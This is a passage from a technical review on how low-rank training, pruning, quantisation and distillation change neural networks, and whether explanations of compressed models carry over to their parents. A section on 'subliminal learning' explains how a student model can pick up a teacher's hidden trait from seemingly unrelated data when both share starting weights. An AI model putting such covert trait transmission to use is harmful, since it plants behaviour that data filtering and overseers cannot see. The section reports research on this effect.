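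In the two-dimensional example, let both factors be the column (1, −1), so their product has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Let the loss be half the squared distance to the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). All entries of G are then −2, so G·V and Uᵀ·G are both zero. Training stops there, although a rank-1 matrix along (1, 1) would have a quarter of the loss. This point is a saddle, and a small random nudge is enough to escape it. From small random factors, gradient descent on this problem almost always ends at the truncated matrix, so here the two routes give the same result.

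Truncating a trained matrix and training at low rank from the start can give different results when some errors matter more than others. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) studied matrices that translate a language model's intermediate activations into a form its last layer can decode. These matrices are not part of the model's weights, but they allow a clean comparison of the two methods. Each is the identity matrix plus a learned correction. For GPT-2 Small, they trained one correction with no rank limit, truncated it to rank 64, and trained another at rank 64 from the start.

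The best rank-64 approximation kept only 59% of the energy of the unrestricted correction. At the final layer, this truncation raised the divergence between the translator's predictions and the model's by 54%. The correction trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the unrestricted one, a gap smaller than the variation between random seeds. Pettyjohn and colleagues conclude that low-rank training finds a different solution instead of compressing the unrestricted one.

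The two rank-64 matrices must differ, since they perform so differently, but they could still use similar subspaces with different strengths. An overlap score would show whether they do, and it would need no alignment because both matrices act on the activations of the same frozen model. Plain truncation ignores how the activations are distributed. An activation-aware version, or some retraining after truncation, might have closed part of the performance gap.

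### What deep linear networks show

Researchers can work out exactly which directions training uses in networks without nonlinearities. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied networks that multiply an input by L square matrices of width d. Each matrix starts as a random rotation scaled by a small number ε. The inputs are preprocessed to vary equally in all directions, and the correlation matrix between inputs and target outputs has a low rank r.

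Yaras and colleagues prove that after any number of steps t, the matrix of layer l has the form

Wₗ(t) = Uₗ · [ W̃ₗ(t), 0 ; 0, ρ(t)·I ] · Vₗᵀ

Here Uₗ and Vₗ are rotations that never change. All the learning happens in the block W̃ₗ, which has only 2r rows and columns. In the other d − 2r directions, the matrix only multiplies by ρ, which starts at ε and never grows. The block has size 2r because r directions come from the inputs that matter for the task, and another r come from the target outputs, carried back through the initial weights.

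The product of the layers has two parts, the product of the small blocks and a remainder of size ρ^L. With three layers and ε = 0.001, the remainder is at most one billionth. Training the wide network is therefore almost equivalent to training the small blocks alone, though Yaras and colleagues don't claim a fully rigorous proof of this step. With d = 1,000, r = 5 and three layers, the blocks have 300 weights and the wide network has three million. In their experiment with these values of d and r, the compressed network followed nearly the same path as the wide one and converged about ten times faster.

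They then ask whether an ordinary network of width 2r would train just as efficiently, and answer "no in general". They tested this on matrix completion, where the network has to fill in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 from 20% of its entries. The compressed network needed fewer steps than an ordinary network of the same width. The assumed rank sets the width of both networks, but the compressed network needed about the same number of steps whatever rank they assumed. All runs continued until the training loss was practically zero, so the difference they report is in training speed.

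A compressed network has the same shape as a narrow one once the fixed rotations are multiplied into the outer layers. It has an advantage because its rotations come from the wide network's initial weights and the data. Its small blocks therefore start out connected to the directions the wide network would use, while a narrow network with random weights has to learn useful directions. Getting the rotations doesn't require training the wide network, whereas lottery-ticket masks come from the end of the parent's training.

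The directions matter even when they aren't exactly right. In matrix completion, the observed entries don't form a low-rank matrix, so the best directions change during training. When Yaras and colleagues kept the outer directions fixed, the compressed network diverged from the wide network's path late in training and ended with a fairly high error on the missing entries. Training these directions at a hundredth of the usual learning rate largely solved the problem.

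In this setting, a wide network's weights are exactly related to those of a much smaller one, provided that both start from the same directions. The theorem assumes small orthogonal initial weights and a network without nonlinearities, so it doesn't show that wide networks used in practice have such a small trainable core.

### Thin factors in image classifiers

In *Initialization and Regularization of Factorized Neural Layers*, Khodak, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2021) tried to make factorised training imitate ordinary training more closely. Their spectral initialisation draws a full-size random matrix, truncates its SVD to rank r, and scales each factor by the square roots of the remaining singular values. This is still training from scratch, because the matrix is random and not taken from a trained network. Unlike those of Yaras and colleagues, the starting directions carry no information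 about the task. The initialisation mainly gives the product of the factors a sensible scale.

Khodak and colleagues also changed weight decay, which normally penalises the two factors separately, with ‖U‖² + ‖V‖². That sum depends on the arbitrary choice of factors. For example, the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 2 is the product of (2, 2) and (1, 1), which gives a sum of 10, but also of the balanced pair (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, 1.41), which gives 8. They instead used Frobenius decay, which penalises ‖U·Vᵀ‖² and gives 16 for either pair.

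The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-100 for networks with 10% or 2% of the original weights. The pruning and lottery-ticket figures are the best results from earlier papers.

| Method | ResNet-32, double width, 10% | ResNet-32, double width, 2% | VGG-19, 10% | VGG-19, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned after training | 72.3 | 60.7 | 73.8 | 71.7 |
| Lottery ticket | 72.4 | 63.4 | 74.1 | 71.6 |
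| Thin factors, standard settings | 72.7 | 61.1 | 62.3 | 42.8 |
| Thin factors, both changes | 74.4 | 61.4 | 65.6 | 46.4 |

The full networks reached 75.4% and 73.4%. Thin factors trained from scratch could beat networks that inherited weights or a mask from a trained parent, but only in the ResNet. There, using either change without the other lowered accuracy. The drop was at most about one percentage point in three of the four cases, but Frobenius decay alone lowered it by 5.8 points in the network with 2% of the weights.

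Training a weight matrix as a product of factors can change the resulting network even when the factors don't restrict the matrix's rank. Khodak and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with factors large enough to produce any weight matrix, then multiplied them together. With Frobenius decay, the factorised network reached 94.1% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for ordinary training, although both networks had the same final shape and the same penalty on their matrices.

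These experiments compare accuracies and say nothing about whether the factors span the same subspaces as a truncated trained network would.

### Low-rank pretraining of language models

*LaX* (2025) reports that early attempts to pretrain language models with thin factors often performed worse than dense training. More recent work has reduced or reversed this gap. *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* (2026) used equal computation to train factorised and dense models with 100 million to 780 million parameters. The factorised models had lower perplexity than dense models with the same number of parameters. The paper's training method gave perplexity 6–17% lower than training the factors with AdamW, the standard optimiser.

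*Spectral Compact Training* (2026) keeps every weight matrix in truncated SVD form throughout training and attributes the remaining gap with dense training to the learning rate rather than the limited rank. Storing the directions and singular values separately removes most of the ambiguity in how each matrix is split into factors. The paper compares its models with dense training by how well they converge. Measuring their overlap with a truncated dense model would take little extra work once the neurons were aligned.

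In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-style models with up to 350 million parameters by five methods and compared their internals with those of models given ordinary full-rank training. Only some of the five methods restrict the weights themselves.

| Method | Where low rank comes in | Perplexity at 350 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank training | Nowhere | 19.4 |
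| GaLore | Each gradient step | 19.9 |
| Fira | The optimiser's running statistics, which rescale a full-rank step | 17.4 |
| CoLA | The weights, with a nonlinearity between the factors | 19.6 |
| SLTrain | The weights, plus a sparse matrix | 20.6 |
| ReLoRA | Each round of updates, which is then merged into the weights | 30.0 |

Shivagunde and colleagues measured loss barriers between models trained by different methods, leaving out CoLA because its nonlinearity prevents the factors from being multiplied together. The barriers ranged from about 2 to 8 and grew during training. They conclude that each method reaches a distinct basin, but they did not align neurons and trained each model only once. Theus and colleagues found a barrier of 4.35 before alignment between two small language models that differed only in their random seed. Barriers of this size therefore don't show that low-rank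 training leads further from a full-rank solution than a second full-rank run would.

Singular values are more informative here because they don't depend on the order of neurons, though they leave out the directions. GaLore came closest to the distribution of singular values in full-rank training, but no low-rank method fully matched the rank of the full-rank weights.

CKA, which is also unaffected by rotation, showed the largest differences from full-rank training in the middle layers. CoLA's activations were nearly perpendicular to the full-rank model's at every layer, but a rotated residual stream would cause this even if both models had the same features.

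None of these experiments measures how much the subspaces of a model truncated after training overlap with those of a model trained with low-rank factors from the start. Shivagunde and colleagues come closest. They compare spectra and activations, but against the full-rank model rather than a factorised copy of it.

ReLoRA may have done poorly because Shivagunde and colleagues left out its warm-up. *LOST* (2025) explains that ReLoRA normally begins with a phase of full-rank training. During this phase, the network can learn useful directions before the low-rank restriction applies, much as rewinding gives a lottery ticket weights that have already had some training. The study didn't include a run with the warm-up, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from leaving it out. Despite its weak result, ReLoRA had the activations closest to the full-rank model's, averaged over layers. Fira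 had the lowest perplexity, but its activations were among the furthest from the full-rank model's.

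## What a compressed model reveals about its parent

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do, which is easier in small networks than in large ones. Some study a compressed model for its own sake, for example because a company uses it in a product. They can test every claim on that model, so the parent hardly matters. Others study the compressed model as a simpler stand-in for its parent. Their findings are at first only hypotheses about the parent, and how plausible these are depends on how developers made the small model.

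| Compressed model | Shared with the parent by construction | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned or rounded, not retrained | Surviving weights, in known positions | Whether features and outputs survive the missing or altered weights |
| Pruned, then retrained | Starting weights and the mask or layer shapes | Whether neurons keep their roles |
| Distilled into new random weights | The parent's outputs as training targets | Whether the student reaches those outputs in the same way |
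| Trained small from scratch | The task, and perhaps the data | Everything inside the network |

The same question comes up in reverse when developers use features found in a full-size model to monitor a compressed copy.

### Pruning or rounding without retraining

A weight that survives pruning keeps exactly the value it had in the parent, but its neuron may receive different inputs and respond differently. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured this in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, using the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find in activations. They trained one SAE on a language model and another on its pruned version, and counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature of the other SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table shows results for Gemma 3 1B, whose perplexity before pruning was 64.

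| Weights removed | Features that survived, magnitude / Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude / Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% / 84% | 94 / 286 |
| 30% | 52% / 67% | 333 / 822 |
| 60% | 1% / 17% | over 1,000,000 / 110,751 |

With 20% or 30% of the weights removed, Wanda pruning preserved more features than magnitude pruning but damaged the model's predictions more. An SAE can still describe a network's activations after the network has lost the ability to predict text. When Wanda removed half of Gemma 3's weights, the model's perplexity rose to about 34,000, but an SAE trained on the original model left only 2.4% of the variance in activations unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning.

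The survival rates also need a better baseline. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same model with different random seeds, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched. They take the much higher rates between original and pruned models as a sign that the comparison works. But they used a single seed as the reference for those comparisons, and if both SAEs started from the same random weights, that may explain part of the agreement. Training two SAEs on the same model with the same seed but different text would show how much of the agreement comes from the shared starting weights.

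In these experiments, features that respond rarely survived far better than those that respond often. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth. However, surviving features were no more important to the model's output than lost ones. Disabling a feature from either group changed the output by nearly the same amount, differing by at most 1.2%. The test may have missed differences between single features, because it also replaced the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction of them. The reconstruction error could hide such differences if Borobia and colleagues compared the result with the untouched model, as their description suggests.

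Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. With six bits, each weight is stored as one of 64 integers, from −32 to 31, which is multiplied by a step size. If the largest weight in a row is 0.62, the step is 0.62/31 = 0.02, and a weight of 0.047 rounds to 0.04. Nearly all the weights change slightly, but none disappears unless it rounds to zero.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) avoided the problem of matching two SAEs by using the same one for the original and the rounded model. He ran both models on the same text and correlated each SAE feature's activations in one with its activations in the other, counting a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9. With seven-bit weights, Gemma-2-2B had a perplexity 5.6% lower than the original's, yet 18.7% of its active features did not survive. With six bits, only 51.3% survived. None of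 the rest fell below a correlation of 0.5, so rounding degraded them but didn't destroy them. Whether a correlation of 0.8 is too low depends on how a developer plans to use the feature.

Duan also pruned both of his models until their perplexity was close to that of the six-bit versions. Pruning and rounding mostly damaged the same features. Between 79% and 86% of the features damaged by either method were damaged by both. Features with high peak activations were the safest. Vulnerability therefore seems to depend largely on the parent's features rather than on how the weights change.

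### Pruning followed by more training

Further training can repair a pruned network's accuracy, but it can also give its neurons new roles. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested this on three ResNet-50 image classifiers. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained. Unstructured pruning keeps every neuron or channel (here called a unit), so they could compare each with its counterpart in the original network.

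They labelled units by network dissection, which uses images in which people have marked colours, textures, objects and scenes. The method finds the pixels where a unit is most active, then divides their overlap with a marked concept by the total area they cover together. The unit counts as interpretable if the result is above 5%. For example, if a unit is highly active on 100 pixels and a dog covers 200, an overlap of 20 gives 20/280, or 7%, so the unit would count as a dog detector. This threshold is low, so the unit may also respond to things other than dogs.

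Among 2,048 late units, the number that were interpretable barely changed until only about 17% of the weights remained, roughly the point where accuracy also began to fall. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept, so about 56% of the original labels still applied. The number of interpretable units can stay stable while what individual units detect changes considerably.

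This partial agreement fits the finding that lottery tickets return to solutions close to earlier ones. Some of the agreement may come from the mask alone. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) rewound pruned networks to their initial random weights and found interpretable neurons before any retraining, many of which detected simple concepts such as colours. Their weights were random, but the trained parent had determined which weights to keep.

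Average accuracy is an even weaker guide to whether a pruned network behaves like its parent. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50 networks at each level of pruning, removing weights gradually during training. For every ImageNet test image, they compared the most common answer of the pruned networks with that of the unpruned ones.

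| Networks | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change | Images with a different most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.7% | – | – |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

A class counts as changed if its accuracy shifted relative to the overall average. Hooker and colleagues tested 1,000 classes at the 5% level, so about 50 would count as changed by chance, and the figures for 16-bit weights and 30% pruning are only slightly higher. The last column also has a high baseline. Storing weights with 16 bits barely affects a network, yet the most common answer differed on about 2,000 of the 50,000 images, probably because the networks came from separate training runs. The effects of heavy pruning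 are clearly larger than either baseline.

The affected images were harder than average, and unpruned networks classified only 40% of them correctly. Participants in an 85-person study judged that 44% of these images required telling closely related classes apart, compared with 9% of other images. An explanation based on typical images could therefore fit both a pruned network and its parent but fail on the images where the two disagree. Because Hooker and colleagues compared groups of networks, we can't tell from their results how often a particular pruned network disagrees with its own parent.

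### What a distilled student keeps

Distillation doesn't require a student that starts from random weights to compute its outputs the same way its teacher does. But many students don't start from random weights. DistilGPT-2's developers initialised its six layers from every other layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 before distillation, so it is closer to a pruned model that has been retrained than to a student with new weights.

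Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared the two models on two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out in GPT-2. In the John and Mary task, which Tigges and colleagues also studied, the model has to supply the right name. In the other, it has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The average CKA score between layers at matching relative depths was 0.92, which suggests that the two models' representations are very similar.

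On the first task, accuracy fell from 94.8% in GPT-2 to 35.2% in DistilGPT-2, below the 50% expected from guessing. None of the DistilGPT-2 heads that were matched to GPT-2's name-mover heads took over their function of attending to the correct name. On the second task, accuracy fell only from 94.0% to 87.3%. A head in DistilGPT-2's layer 4 behaved like the head in GPT-2's layer 9 that compares the years, with an average correlation of 0.945 between their attention patterns.

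Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as the student moving a mechanism to an earlier layer. Inheritance may be a simpler explanation. The teacher and student heads are both head number 1 in their layers, and student layer 4 may well have started as a copy of teacher layer 9. If so, the head stayed in its original layer and kept its inherited weights while layers around it were removed. Comparing the two heads' weights would show whether this happened.

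The student's loss of the name task could not be seen from its high CKA score, but its perplexity was some warning. It was 49.3 on WikiText-2, compared with the teacher's 33.0, so the student was a weaker model overall rather than an equally good one that worked differently.

The loss of the name circuit is also uncertain. In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) also studied GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Their main task was continuing a sequence of numbers, and they report similar patterns of transfer on the name task. In the number task, the student reorganised and merged the teacher's components and relied more heavily on fewer of them. The student had no counterpart to one teacher head that detects related items in the sequence.

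For the number task, Haskins and Adams kept only components whose removal reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one by at least 20%. They measured this preference as a difference in logits. Disabling the whole circuit lowered it from 6.12 to −0.28 in GPT-2 and from 3.75 to −0.31 in DistilGPT-2, so both circuits were necessary. But if two heads in the teacher can replace each other, removing either one alone may have little effect, and this procedure can miss both. A student with no spare head would then appear to rely on fewer components partly because its teacher had backups that the method didn't find.

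A developer can also train a student model directly to match its teacher's internals. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) pairs the heads of a known circuit in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with heads in a one-billion-parameter student, and trains the student's heads to match their partners. Its evaluation compares each student head with its partner and, as a control, with other heads in the teacher's circuit, because heads in the same circuit may resemble each other anyway.

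### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model can pick up a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait, if both models share an initialisation. In a typical experiment, a teacher instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest, and find that it names cats as its favourite animal more often.

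A model with two weights shows why it can matter that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose the model's output for number sequences is w₁ + w₂ and its fondness for cats is w₁. Teacher and student both start at (0, 0), and fine-tuning moves the teacher to (1, 0). The student is trained only to match the teacher's number output, which is now 1. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and moves the student to (0.5, 0.5), so its fondness for cats rises to 0.5. A student that starts at (−1, 3) has a number output of 2, and the same training moves it to (−1.5, 2.5). Its fondness for cats falls from −1 to −1.5, further from the teacher's value of 1.

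Suppose a student and a teacher start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small vector δ. Let J be the matrix that converts small weight changes into output changes. One step of training the student to imitate the teacher on any input changes the student's weights by η·Jᵀ·J·δ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this step with δ is η·‖J·δ‖², which can't be negative, so the first step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights.

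The effect is less dependable in real language models than this calculation might suggest. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiments with open models. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains only a low-rank matrix that it adds to them. When the preference was for wolves and the model was Qwen2.5-7B, wolves appeared in 9% of answers before fine-tuning. Afterwards they appeared in 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Without a system prompt in the evaluation, the rank-32 figure dropped to 13%. The effect disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Llama 3.1 didn't show it at all.

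In these experiments, the teacher was the student model given an extra instruction, so their weights were identical and the calculation above doesn't apply directly. The results still suggest that the compression method matters. A student with copied or pruned layers may take on traits of its parent that the training data don't show, while a student that starts from new random weights can't acquire them this way. Nief and colleagues didn't test pruned students, whose missing weights could weaken the effect.

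### Sparse models and bridges to dense ones

Researchers can also train a network that is easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code without using a parent model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

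Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with all others fixed at their average activation. These circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections in a sparse model as in a dense model with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Disabling the circuits severely impaired performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

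*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and finds understandable roles for a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers, far more than in dense ones. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention and feedforward layer. A bridge consists of an encoder, which translates dense activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which translates them back. Besides ordinary text prediction, training had three aims:

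1. The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
2. If a text passes through the early layers of the dense model, crosses a bridge and continues in the sparse model, the predictions should match those of the dense model alone.
3. The same should hold when the text starts in the sparse model and crosses to the dense one.

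Each of the eight layers could come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. Training covered only the mixtures that switch models once.

The bridges can also translate a change in the sparse model into a change in the dense one. For example, a sparse channel might have the value 3 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one. To make the dense model treat a double mark as a single one, researchers would multiply the difference of −5 by the direction that the bridge assigns to this channel and add the result to the dense activations. When Gao and colleagues did this with a real channel, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a similar but weaker effect.

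These results come from two hand-picked channels in small models, and Gao and colleagues call them preliminary. They are good evidence that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark along the predicted direction at that point, but they don't show that it computes this information in the same steps as the sparse model. The bridged sparse model also isn't independent of the dense one, because it was trained to work with the dense model's activations.

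Another test compared sparse and dense models without a bridge. In one sparse model, a circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Under this explanation, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The shared error suggests that the models use the same method, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

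### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network may reproduce the same behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In it, they found 85 circuits that each gave every correct answer with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates.

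They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry it out. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, in which they ran the network on one input, recorded the activations that supposedly hold an intermediate result, and inserted them while the network processed another input. If the algorithm is right, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output would after the same swap. Two different algorithms for XOR passed this test perfectly, in 159 arrangements of neurons.

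The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron or connection that contributes little, so the count may exaggerate the disagreement. It is also unclear how the result applies to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a classifier for handwritten zeros and ones.

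A pruned network can mislead researchers about its parent, because pruning may keep one sufficient circuit and delete another that the parent also uses. Suppose a parent answers "yes" if relu(x₁) + relu(x₂) is above 0.5, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in all the test data, either 0 or 1. Deleting the second neuron leaves every answer unchanged. A researcher who studies the pruned network will correctly find that its answers depend only on x₁, but would be wrong to conclude the same about the parent, which still answers "yes" at x = (1, 1) if someone disables its first neuron.

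Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is pragmatic: an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. This may be enough for someone who only wants to explain the compressed model. Another is to prefer the smallest circuit, but in their experiments size didn't narrow the explanations to one, and a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm. A third is to demand more of each explanation, such as accounting for the components it leaves out. They also consider that it may never be possible to choose one explanation from the evidence, as with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions.

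In the example, requiring the explanation to account for the omitted neuron would expose the error. The result can still depend on how one disables a component. Setting a neuron to zero may give later layers inputs they never normally receive. Resampling replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on another input, which keeps it in its usual range. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that these two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons.

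### Checks before carrying an explanation to the parent

The tests so far suggest a procedure for researchers who want to apply an explanation of a compressed model to its parent.

1. Compare the answers of the two models input by input, including rare and difficult inputs. Where the answers differ, the explanation can't be right for both models without some change.
2. Find the corresponding parts of the parent. After pruning, the record of positions supplies them. Otherwise one has to fit a map such as a bridge, and test it on inputs that played no part in fitting it.
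3. Make the same intervention in both models and compare the effects on the output. The effects should agree in size as well as direction, and should be clearly larger than those of random directions or unmatched heads.
4. Disable the supposed circuit in the parent while leaving the rest intact. If the behaviour survives, the parent has another way to produce it.
5. Repeat the third and fourth checks with more than one method of replacing activations.
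6. Use the explanation to predict an error that nobody has looked for, and see whether the parent makes it.

In the two-neuron example, the first check doesn't detect the difference as long as x₁ and x₂ are equal, but the fourth does. The third check can also succeed for the wrong reason if the map is too flexible, because the map itself may compute what the parent doesn't. Gao and colleagues' linear decoders can do less of this computation than a deep network could.

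As a further control, researchers can repeat the checks on a network of the parent's size that started from different random weights. If the explanation fits this network as well as it fits the parent, it probably describes a common way of solving the task, and studying a small model trained from scratch might have led to the same explanation. If it fits only the parent, the compressed model has preserved something specific to the parent's training run.
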